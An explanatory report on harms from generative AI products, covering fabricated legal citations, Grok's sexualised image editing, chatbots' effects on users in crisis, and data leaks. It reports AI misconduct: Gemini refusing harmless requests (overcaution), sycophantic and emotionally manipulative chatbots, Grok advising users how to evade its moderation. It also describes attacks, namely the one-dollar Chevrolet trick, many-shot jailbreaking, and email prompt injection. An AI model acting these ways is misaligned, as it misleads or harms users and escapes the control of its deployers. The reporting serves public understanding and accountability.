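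A warning can put users on guard, but it helps the subject of an accusation only if readers take it seriously, as the journalist in the Walters case did. There is reason to doubt that most readers are so careful. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) observes that the products still encourage people to assume that a polished answer is correct, and lists a reporter who covers AI among the people misled. Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted in Willison (2026), compares the software to hired writers. He argues that a company would be liable for errors in summaries its staff wrote, and that excusing it when it uses AI instead would reward it for replacing them.

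The practical disagreement is narrower than the legal one. The Munich court left open whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, since the publishers had complained twice. Even the duty that Grünecker favours would have required Google to investigate. The remaining dispute is mainly over who should bear the harm done before the first complaint. The deployers' argument on this point is weak, because the company chose to publish the answer and can compare it with the linked pages, while the person accused may not know that the answer exists.

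### Professional work

Consultants and lawyers can't easily argue that their clients should have checked the work for errors, because checking is part of what the client pays for. Deloitte Australia charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a review of the system that applies penalties to jobseekers on welfare. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI tool. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would repay the final instalment of its fee. The government department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

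Courts have seen far more of this. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database at the end of 2025, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The database includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI, and it doesn't count fakes that courts never noticed.

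The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first weeks of the fourth, and attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. But some cases enter the database late. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 for earlier years, about 230 more than the database held at the end of 2025. Charlotin apparently found most of those 230 afterwards. If the same happens again, the counts for recent quarters will rise and some of the decline will disappear. Court decisions also come out months after the filings they concern, so improvements in the tools take time to appear in the data.

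Better models may not be the whole explanation either. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its legal citations, a higher rate than some older models. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including obscure ones that take longer to look up. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). To catch these errors, a clerk has to read the cited case, which takes longer than the minute needed to discover that a case doesn't exist. Courts may therefore be missing more errors than before.

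Charlotin does not think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts, given how few cases there are "all things considered". In October, the database held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States, where federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. The database can't give a true rate, though, because nobody knows how many filings used AI.

The usual penalty is modest. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the US entries in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Only 158 of the lawyers' entries recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. These sums include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. A further count found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587. Many of the rest ended with a warning. In November a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions,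 equal to the median, on two lawyers, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

The heavy penalties tend to go to lawyers who hide the error or repeat it. One promised the Alabama Supreme Court not to cite invented cases again and then cited one in the next sentence, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. A New York lawyer whose false citations had already lost the client the case must pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed them, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer over four invented cases and several unrelated violations. When a federal judge asked her for copies of the four cases, she sent 1,395 pages of other cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney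 Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The judge imposed a $7,500 penalty, which she agreed to pay off at $250 a month, but she had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

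## How do products come to produce offensive, biased or sexual content?

Generative AI products produce offensive, biased or sexual content for four main reasons: a user deliberately elicits it, the deployer changes the product's instructions, a correction for bias goes too far, or a company releases a feature with weak limits. Many of the best-known cases did little more than embarrass the company. The major exception is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which posted millions of sexualised images on the social network X in under two weeks around New Year 2026. Many were altered photographs of real women.

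A company has a stronger incentive to fix a fault that embarrasses it than one that injures someone else. When a delivery firm's chatbot swears at customers, the firm itself is hurt most, and it will usually fix the fault within a day. But a sexual image of a real person harms a third party, and the company whose product generated it may gain users in the meantime.

### Provoked chatbots

The two standard examples are no longer recent. In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he said, then offered one dollar for a large SUV. The chatbot accepted and called the offer legally binding. Bakke never got the car, and the dealer took the chatbot down. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, couldn't get information about a missing parcel from the delivery firm DPD's chatbot, so he got it to swear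 and to write a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed a system update from the day before and switched off the AI part of the service.

Such tricks work because the model may follow the customer's message instead of the deployer's system prompt. Developers have since trained models to give the system prompt priority, so requests this simple succeed less often. A filter for rude words would have caught the swearing but not the one-dollar car deal. If DPD's explanation is right, the update introduced the fault and Beauchamp only exposed it.

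### Gemini's overcorrection

Image generators learn stereotypes from the pictures they are trained on, so an uncorrected model may draw mostly white men when a user asks for pictures of doctors. Google tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a wider range of people. In February 2024 users found that it did this even for historical subjects. For example, it drew Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that the tuning had not allowed for requests where a range of people made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google brought the feature back that August with a new image model, at first for paying subscribers.

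The Gemini case is also in the past, but the underlying problem remains, because removing the correction brings back the stereotypes and applying it everywhere produces absurd results. A tester who checked only whether Gemini's pictures showed enough variety would have passed it. The images offended many people but did not single out anyone, and the main damage was to Google's reputation.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

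Grok has a public account on X that replies when a user tags it. On 14 May 2025 the account began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, to answers on unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process early that morning and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. In February it had also blamed an employee for an unapproved instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

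After the May episode xAI promised three controls:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts, so that anyone could see changes to them.
- It would stop employees from changing the prompt without a review.
- It would have a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Less than eight weeks later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X. It also called itself "MechaHitler" and drew attention to people's Jewish surnames, according to Colorado Newsline's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. In response to users, it wrote violent sexual fantasies about a real political commentator. xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped the account replying and apologised on 12 July. It attributed the posts to an update in the software around the model that had restored old instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending people and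 to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it copied extremist users.

The explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The historian Angus Johnston pointed out that in one widely shared thread, Grok introduced antisemitism with no earlier bigoted post to copy.

None of the promised controls prevented the July episode. xAI did not call the July update unauthorised, so the new review process either approved it or did not cover that part of the software. The published prompts helped outsiders investigate by showing that xAI had recently added a line encouraging "politically incorrect" claims and removed it on 8 July. But the instructions xAI blamed were elsewhere in its software. The update also ran for 16 hours, a long time for a company with a round-the-clock monitoring team.

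### Grok's image editing

On 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could reply to a stranger's photo, tag Grok and describe a change, and Grok would post the result publicly in the same conversation. Many users asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The people shown included actresses, musicians and ordinary users.

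Other tools could already make such images, but Grok's tool was free, needed no skill and delivered the result to an audience that often included the victim. It also brought X a lot of traffic. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that the company had put little effort into limiting what Grok could produce. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. None of the three annual risk reports that X had published under EU law mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Oregon, which sued in November 2026, alleges that Grok lacked standard industry protections, including adequate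 red teaming before release and filters on requests and outputs. The company had also promoted a "spicy" mode that turned images into sexualised video clips, which Oregon argues was part of an effort to stand out from competitors.

The company disputes this account. In a statement quoted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), it said that the people responsible had broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said its classifiers now check every request before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards. Some users do try to get round safeguards, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the first week of January, when Grok publicly carried out hundreds of thousands of such requests for anyone who tagged it.

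### Counting the images

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to classify each image as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts over the nine days, or 41%, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, used a broader definition and a slightly longer period. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That scales up to about 3 million images. The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

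The sample is large enough to estimate the total well, but the estimate for children is based on only 101 images. Even if CCDH classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true figure could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

CCDH's definition of a sexualized image creates more uncertainty than its sampling. It counted people in swimwear or underwear as well as people in sexual positions, so Musk's picture of himself would qualify. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not look at the original photos or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. The 3 million is therefore not a count of images made without consent. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, but some may not meet a legal definition because the count includes swimwear. Neither estimate gives the number of people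 in the images, which would be a better measure of how many were hurt.

Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual material, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Even by the lower estimate, Grok produced more than forty times that many images in nine days, though a still image isn't equivalent to a video.

According to Oregon's complaint, X and xAI together sent 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US national clearing house in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, a rise of 88%. The reports cover more than Grok's images, and some of the increase could come from the companies checking more closely, so the figures can't show how much harm the feature caused.

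### The restrictions and what testers found

X's first restriction, on 8 January, limited Grok's image creation to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, according to Conger and colleagues, but subscribers could still make the same kinds of image. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* reports that 35 state attorneys general told xAI it had to prevent such images, not just put them behind a paywall. Virginia, which sued alongside Oregon, alleges that the paywall let the company profit from them.

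On 14 January X said it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. xAI separately promised to stop users from generating images of people in skimpy clothing "in jurisdictions where it's illegal", but did not name them. Until that day the chatbot was still producing sexualised images privately, according to Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over*, and on the 15th it seemed to have stopped in at least some places.

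By 22 January, Conger and colleagues found that the public account had begun to ignore most requests for bikinis, though it still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make such images in private. A reporter from The Verge, a technology news site, then tested Grok on photos of himself. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, it undressed him for free on the app, on the website and in the chatbot on X, and the website did not require an account.

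In the most systematic test, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photos of themselves or colleagues, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions (Gairola, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*). *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 3 February 2026) reported that Grok sometimes complied even when the reporters warned it that the person had not consented. Grok did not produce full nudity. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*.

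The comparison with other products shows that a company could build a product that refused such requests. But the reporters chose their own requests, so their results can't show how often ordinary users succeeded.

In June Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some of these deepfakes may predate the restrictions. According to Virginia's lawsuit, the state's investigators tested Grok and found that its moderation was inconsistent and that the chatbot would even advise users on how to avoid it.

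The public account stopped producing this content in large numbers, but people kept creating it privately at a rate that nobody outside the company has measured. The two published estimates end on 8 January, the day of the first restriction. The effect of the paywall is also hard to separate from that of the block six days later, and some users would probably have lost interest anyway. Still, the public account's new refusals are good evidence that the block itself had an effect.

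### Bans, investigations and lawsuits

Malaysia and Indonesia went furthest, temporarily blocking Grok in January. Malaysia restored access later that month after X added safety measures, according to *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026). Indonesia made access conditional on better moderation and formal registration. India instead issued a warning, which led X to block more than 3,500 items and delete over 600 accounts, but officials reportedly considered this inadequate. Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop the images, Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing investigation, and Australia's online safety regulator asked X for details of its safeguards.

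The main formal cases had produced no final decision by early December 2026.

| Authority | First formal step in 2026 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Investigation, 12 January | Open, with no findings; Ofcom narrowed it on 14 October |
| California's attorney general | Investigation, 14 January | Open; the office sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January |
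| European Commission | Formal proceedings, 26 January | Open |
| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits, 23 November | Awaiting the courts |

Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site. In February it announced that it would run its own tests of Grok on X that month and in March, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. But the case is still at the evidence stage, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond.

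In its October update, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed the fault at once. Ofcom therefore set aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had met them. The fix is the investigation's clearest result so far, but Ofcom notes that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the case.

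British law also limits what Ofcom can do about images that users create in private. The Online Safety Act treats an AI image on a social network like any other post. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot that communicates only with its own user, doesn't search multiple websites and can't produce pornography. In February Ofcom concluded that xAI, unlike X, was outside its jurisdiction for this case. Ofcom's investigation therefore focuses on the public network, while the testers' later findings mostly concerned private use.

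The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network. When the case opened, an official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December in the week that an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect, treats the investigation as unfinished. She argues that the EU needed enforcement more than a new rule, because its existing rules already required X to assess such risks. The missing risk assessments support her argument, although nobody can know whether writing them would have led X to delay the feature.

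Victims have also gone to court. xAI became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February, and SpaceX now faces more than a dozen lawsuits from people who say Grok generated sexual images of them, some as minors, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). In a proposed class action in California, xAI tried to make the women suing it reveal their names. The judge refused because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports. In Britain, Jess Asato, a member of parliament, is suing over sexualised images of her. The company argues that obviously fictitious AI content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy. Whatever its legal merits, this defence does not address much of the injury, because an image can humiliate the person in it even when every viewer knows it is fake.

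## How can a chatbot harm the person using it?

A chatbot can harm its user by endorsing a dangerous belief or plan, failing to direct someone in crisis to help, or taking the place of other people. Researchers have repeatedly produced such behaviour in tests, and a few experiments show that it affects how people think. It is much harder to show that a chatbot caused a particular death or breakdown. Dozens of people have sued over such cases, and the best-known lawsuits have settled or are still open.

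### Four proposed mechanisms

Among the ways a chatbot may harm its user, sycophancy, the tendency to agree with them, has the strongest experimental support. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The chatbot therefore learns to agree, even with someone who believes that life is pointless or that strangers are following them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

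*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, and they trusted the flattering model more. The experiments involved ordinary quarrels, so they don't show that a chatbot's agreement can bring on a delusion or a suicide attempt.

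The evidence that a chatbot can harm the person using it comes from case reports. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT's design led it "to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed", according to Courthouse News. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who says he had no history of mental illness, alleges that ChatGPT manipulated him into delusions. His lawsuit was one of seven filed together in November 2025 that accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic (Ortutay, 2025, *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*).

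Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. Safety training makes a model likely to recommend a helpline. But each reply continues the text so far, so after playing a sympathetic confidant for hundreds of messages, the model may become more likely to continue in that style. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) showed a related effect in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They filled a model's input with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions. The more exchanges they included, the more likely the model was to answer the next harmful question. This was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how quickly safeguards weaken in a long, ordinary conversation. The main evidence on that is OpenAI's admission and the transcripts in lawsuits.

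A persona is the character that a chatbot plays, such as a best friend or a romantic partner. In a memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT's human-like mannerisms and constant availability lead users to depend on it instead of other people. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps and found that the apps answered more than a third of them with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt. In experiments, such messages made people stay longer, mostly out of curiosity or anger. Longer chats do not by themselves show dependence, and researchers would have to follow users over months to measure it.

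A chatbot with memory can carry a theme from one conversation to the next, because the software saves notes about the user and adds them to the model's input in later chats. If someone mentions despair on Monday and opens a new chat about homework on Thursday, the model can still receive Monday's note.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models using material from two weeks of real conversations by 38 people. Adding a saved profile of the user tended to make models more agreeable, by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study measured the models' answers, not their effect on users, so the evidence of harm again comes from lawsuits. In one, the family of a teenager who died of an overdose alleges that ChatGPT used his history of drug use to shape later replies (eWeek, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal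 Overdose*).

Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026, said the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. The repetition doesn't prove that ChatGPT's memory carried the theme between sessions, since Mathias may have raised it again himself.

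### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company behind Character.AI, an app where people talk to characters created by other users. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after sexualised conversations with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that the app's design was dangerous and that the company had failed to warn families. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed some of the technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

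Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the US Constitution protected its chatbots' output as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge rejected that argument at that stage and let most of the claims proceed. A judge deciding such a request assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she made no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

If the settlement holds, no court will make a finding on causation in this case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle the case along with other families' lawsuits, including some from Colorado, Texas and New York. In one of the other lawsuits, a chatbot had allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.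 The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the agreement is weak evidence about causation either way.

Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats. The families' lawyers worried about how the company would enforce the ban and how a sudden cut-off would affect teenagers who had come to depend on its characters.

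### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. Their complaint says he started using ChatGPT for homework and came to treat it as a confidant. It alleges that ChatGPT isolated him from his family, discussed methods of suicide and helped him plan his death. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, yet the company never stopped the conversations (summarised in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The 1,275 figure is hard to interpret because it could include replies that urged him to call a suicide helpline.

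OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November. It said Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had broken the terms of use by bypassing its safeguards and using the product without a parent's consent. Much of this could be true alongside the Raines' account, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still give dangerous answers in between. The main dispute is over how those answers affected Adam and whether OpenAI should have prevented them.

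OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the court agrees, the families can't use product liability law, which can hold a company liable for a defective design even if it took reasonable care. They will have to rely on claims such as negligence.

In February 2026 a judge coordinated the Raines' case with 11 others and paused them all until a new judge could take charge. OpenAI supported the coordination, and Matthew Raine opposed it. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits, including the Habib family's. The court had not yet decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

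Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. A state court is considering ChatGPT's role in her death, and in April a federal judge refused to pause a lawsuit over his suicide while that case proceeds, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, mainly over allegedly unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states' cases may be easier to prove, because a state that shows the company misled the public may not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

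### How chatbots answer people in crisis

About one in eight American adolescents and young adults use chatbots for some form of mental health support, according to a survey cited in *VERA-MH* (2026). *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test of what such users might encounter. In it, researchers from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI tested the products the public uses, whereas most earlier tests connected directly to the underlying models.

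A language model played six characters, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow. In half of the conversations the character had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in the other half the character had an explicit plan. There were 960 conversations of 20 turns each, with 120 for each version of a product. A second model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief, discouraging contact with other people or advancing a plan.

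| Product | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "bully cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "best friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even Claude Sonnet 5, which did best, produced at least one instance in 46.7% of its conversations. The three Character.AI characters ran on the same model and had similar scores, so changing the persona made little difference to the overall rate. Liao and colleagues could not tell whether the companion apps did badly because of their training, their system prompts or some other part of their design.

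Several products got worse when the character had a plan, which is when a bad answer is most dangerous. Replika's average rose from 6 harmful instances per conversation to 18, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Part of the companion apps' increase came from replies that took the place of professional care, a category whose definition only four of the six expert reviewers accepted. But replies that glorified suicide, advanced a plan or gave harmful instructions also rose, by a combined 3.6 per conversation.

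Chatbots sometimes recognised a crisis but still answered unsafely. Grok fully recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations, yet had one of the highest rates of harm. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a different method. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians had written the user's messages, and scored each answer against criteria also written by clinicians. The best model met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. In 35.3% of the cases where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step in directing the user to help. Clinicians' own answers scored 98.7%, but the comparison favours them because clinicians set the criteria.

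The differences between products in the Singapore test are large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates are less certain. Experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but not GPT-5.4's individual verdicts. The simulated users spoke as people in Singapore do, which may have affected models trained mainly on American or European conversations. The percentages apply only to severe crises, so they don't measure how often ordinary use goes wrong. Because every conversation was the same length, the test can't show whether safeguards weaken over time.

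### Evidence that chatbots help some users

The best evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to use the chatbot or join a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores among participants with depression had fallen by about 6 points on a 27-point scale in the chatbot group and by fewer than 3 in the waiting-list group. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the programme helped. But staff monitored the conversations, which doesn't normally happen with companion apps, and comparison with a waiting list can't show whether the chatbot itself helped or whether any attention would have had the same effect.

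Ordinary companions may help with loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al.) found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The study followed people for a week, so the benefit could fade or turn into dependence later. The effect probably also varies between users. *K-Bench* (2026), another test of crisis responses, cites research in which the link between heavy use and wellbeing depended on people's social lives offline. A companion that helps one person through a difficult month could make it easier for someone else to stop seeing friends.

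### Harm after use and harm from use

People in distress seek out chatbots, so some of them will come to harm afterwards even if the chatbot has no effect. Worldwide, about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, there would be more than 75,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT's roughly 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025, even if ChatGPT contributed to none of them. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent more than 750 deaths a year. A few dozen lawsuits aren't enough to establish whether it does either, particularly since prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits.

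The same problem arises in individual cases. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist interviewed in Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), expects companies to argue that excessive chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. A transcript can help answer this argument if, for example, it shows that the chatbot talked a user out of confiding in a parent, but it can't show what would have happened otherwise. Courts require less certainty than a scientist would. In California, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not the only cause, so a jury could find OpenAI liable even if it accepted that Adam Raine was already suicidal.

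*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and the choice between text and voice, but participants chose how long to chat. The study therefore does not establish whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people chatted more.

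To separate the two, researchers need groups that differ only in the chatbot they use. It would be unethical to give people in crisis a chatbot known to be dangerous, but a company could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users first. Researchers could then compare the two halves using surveys and, with consent, hospital records. If 2% of high-risk users attempted suicide within a year and the safeguard reduced this to 1.6%, a trial would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By OpenAI's figures, more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of such risk each week, so finding enough people would be easier than obtaining their consent and records. The trial would measure only the part of the chatbot's harm that the safeguard prevents.

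Researchers could also compare regular Character.AI users just under 18 with those just over, because the company's rules have barred only the younger group from open-ended chats since late November 2025. If the chats were causing self-harm, self-harm should have fallen in the younger group relative to the older one. Researchers would need to know who had used the app, and they would learn little if most of the younger group lied about their age or moved to another chatbot.

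## What goes wrong when a product leaks data or acts on its own?

Generative AI products leak private data mainly through ordinary design faults and through hostile text that gets the model to reveal the data. Products that can run commands may also delete data or break working systems, sometimes permanently. Companies can limit this damage without relying on the model's judgement, mainly by restricting what the product can do. Researchers have measured the effect of only a few of these limits.

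### Shared chats in search results

Search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok by August 2025, according to *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025). The chats were exposed through the product's share button, not an attack. When a user pressed it, perhaps to send a chat to a friend, the software created a web page for the chat. xAI left those pages open to search engines and didn't warn users. The chats included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. Forbes, which broke the story, contacted two of the users, and neither knew their chats were public.

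OpenAI had already withdrawn a similar feature from ChatGPT. Users had to choose a chat and then tick a box to let search engines find it, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*. Google still indexed more than 4,500 chats, some of them highly personal, and OpenAI concluded that the feature made accidental sharing too easy. The much larger number for Grok suggests that asking users first helps. But OpenAI's experiment was short, and the figures don't show how many chats each product's users shared in total.

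Once somebody notices this kind of leak, the company can easily stop it by blocking search engines from the pages, but retrieving copies that other people have already made is much harder.

### Instructions hidden in an email

Prompt injection requires an attacker, but the attacker doesn't need to break into anything. If a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to send private files elsewhere, the model may follow that instruction, because it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in the email.

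In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that this kind of theft becomes possible when a product can read private data, reads text that an outsider could have written, and can send information out. An office assistant that handles email can easily meet all three conditions.

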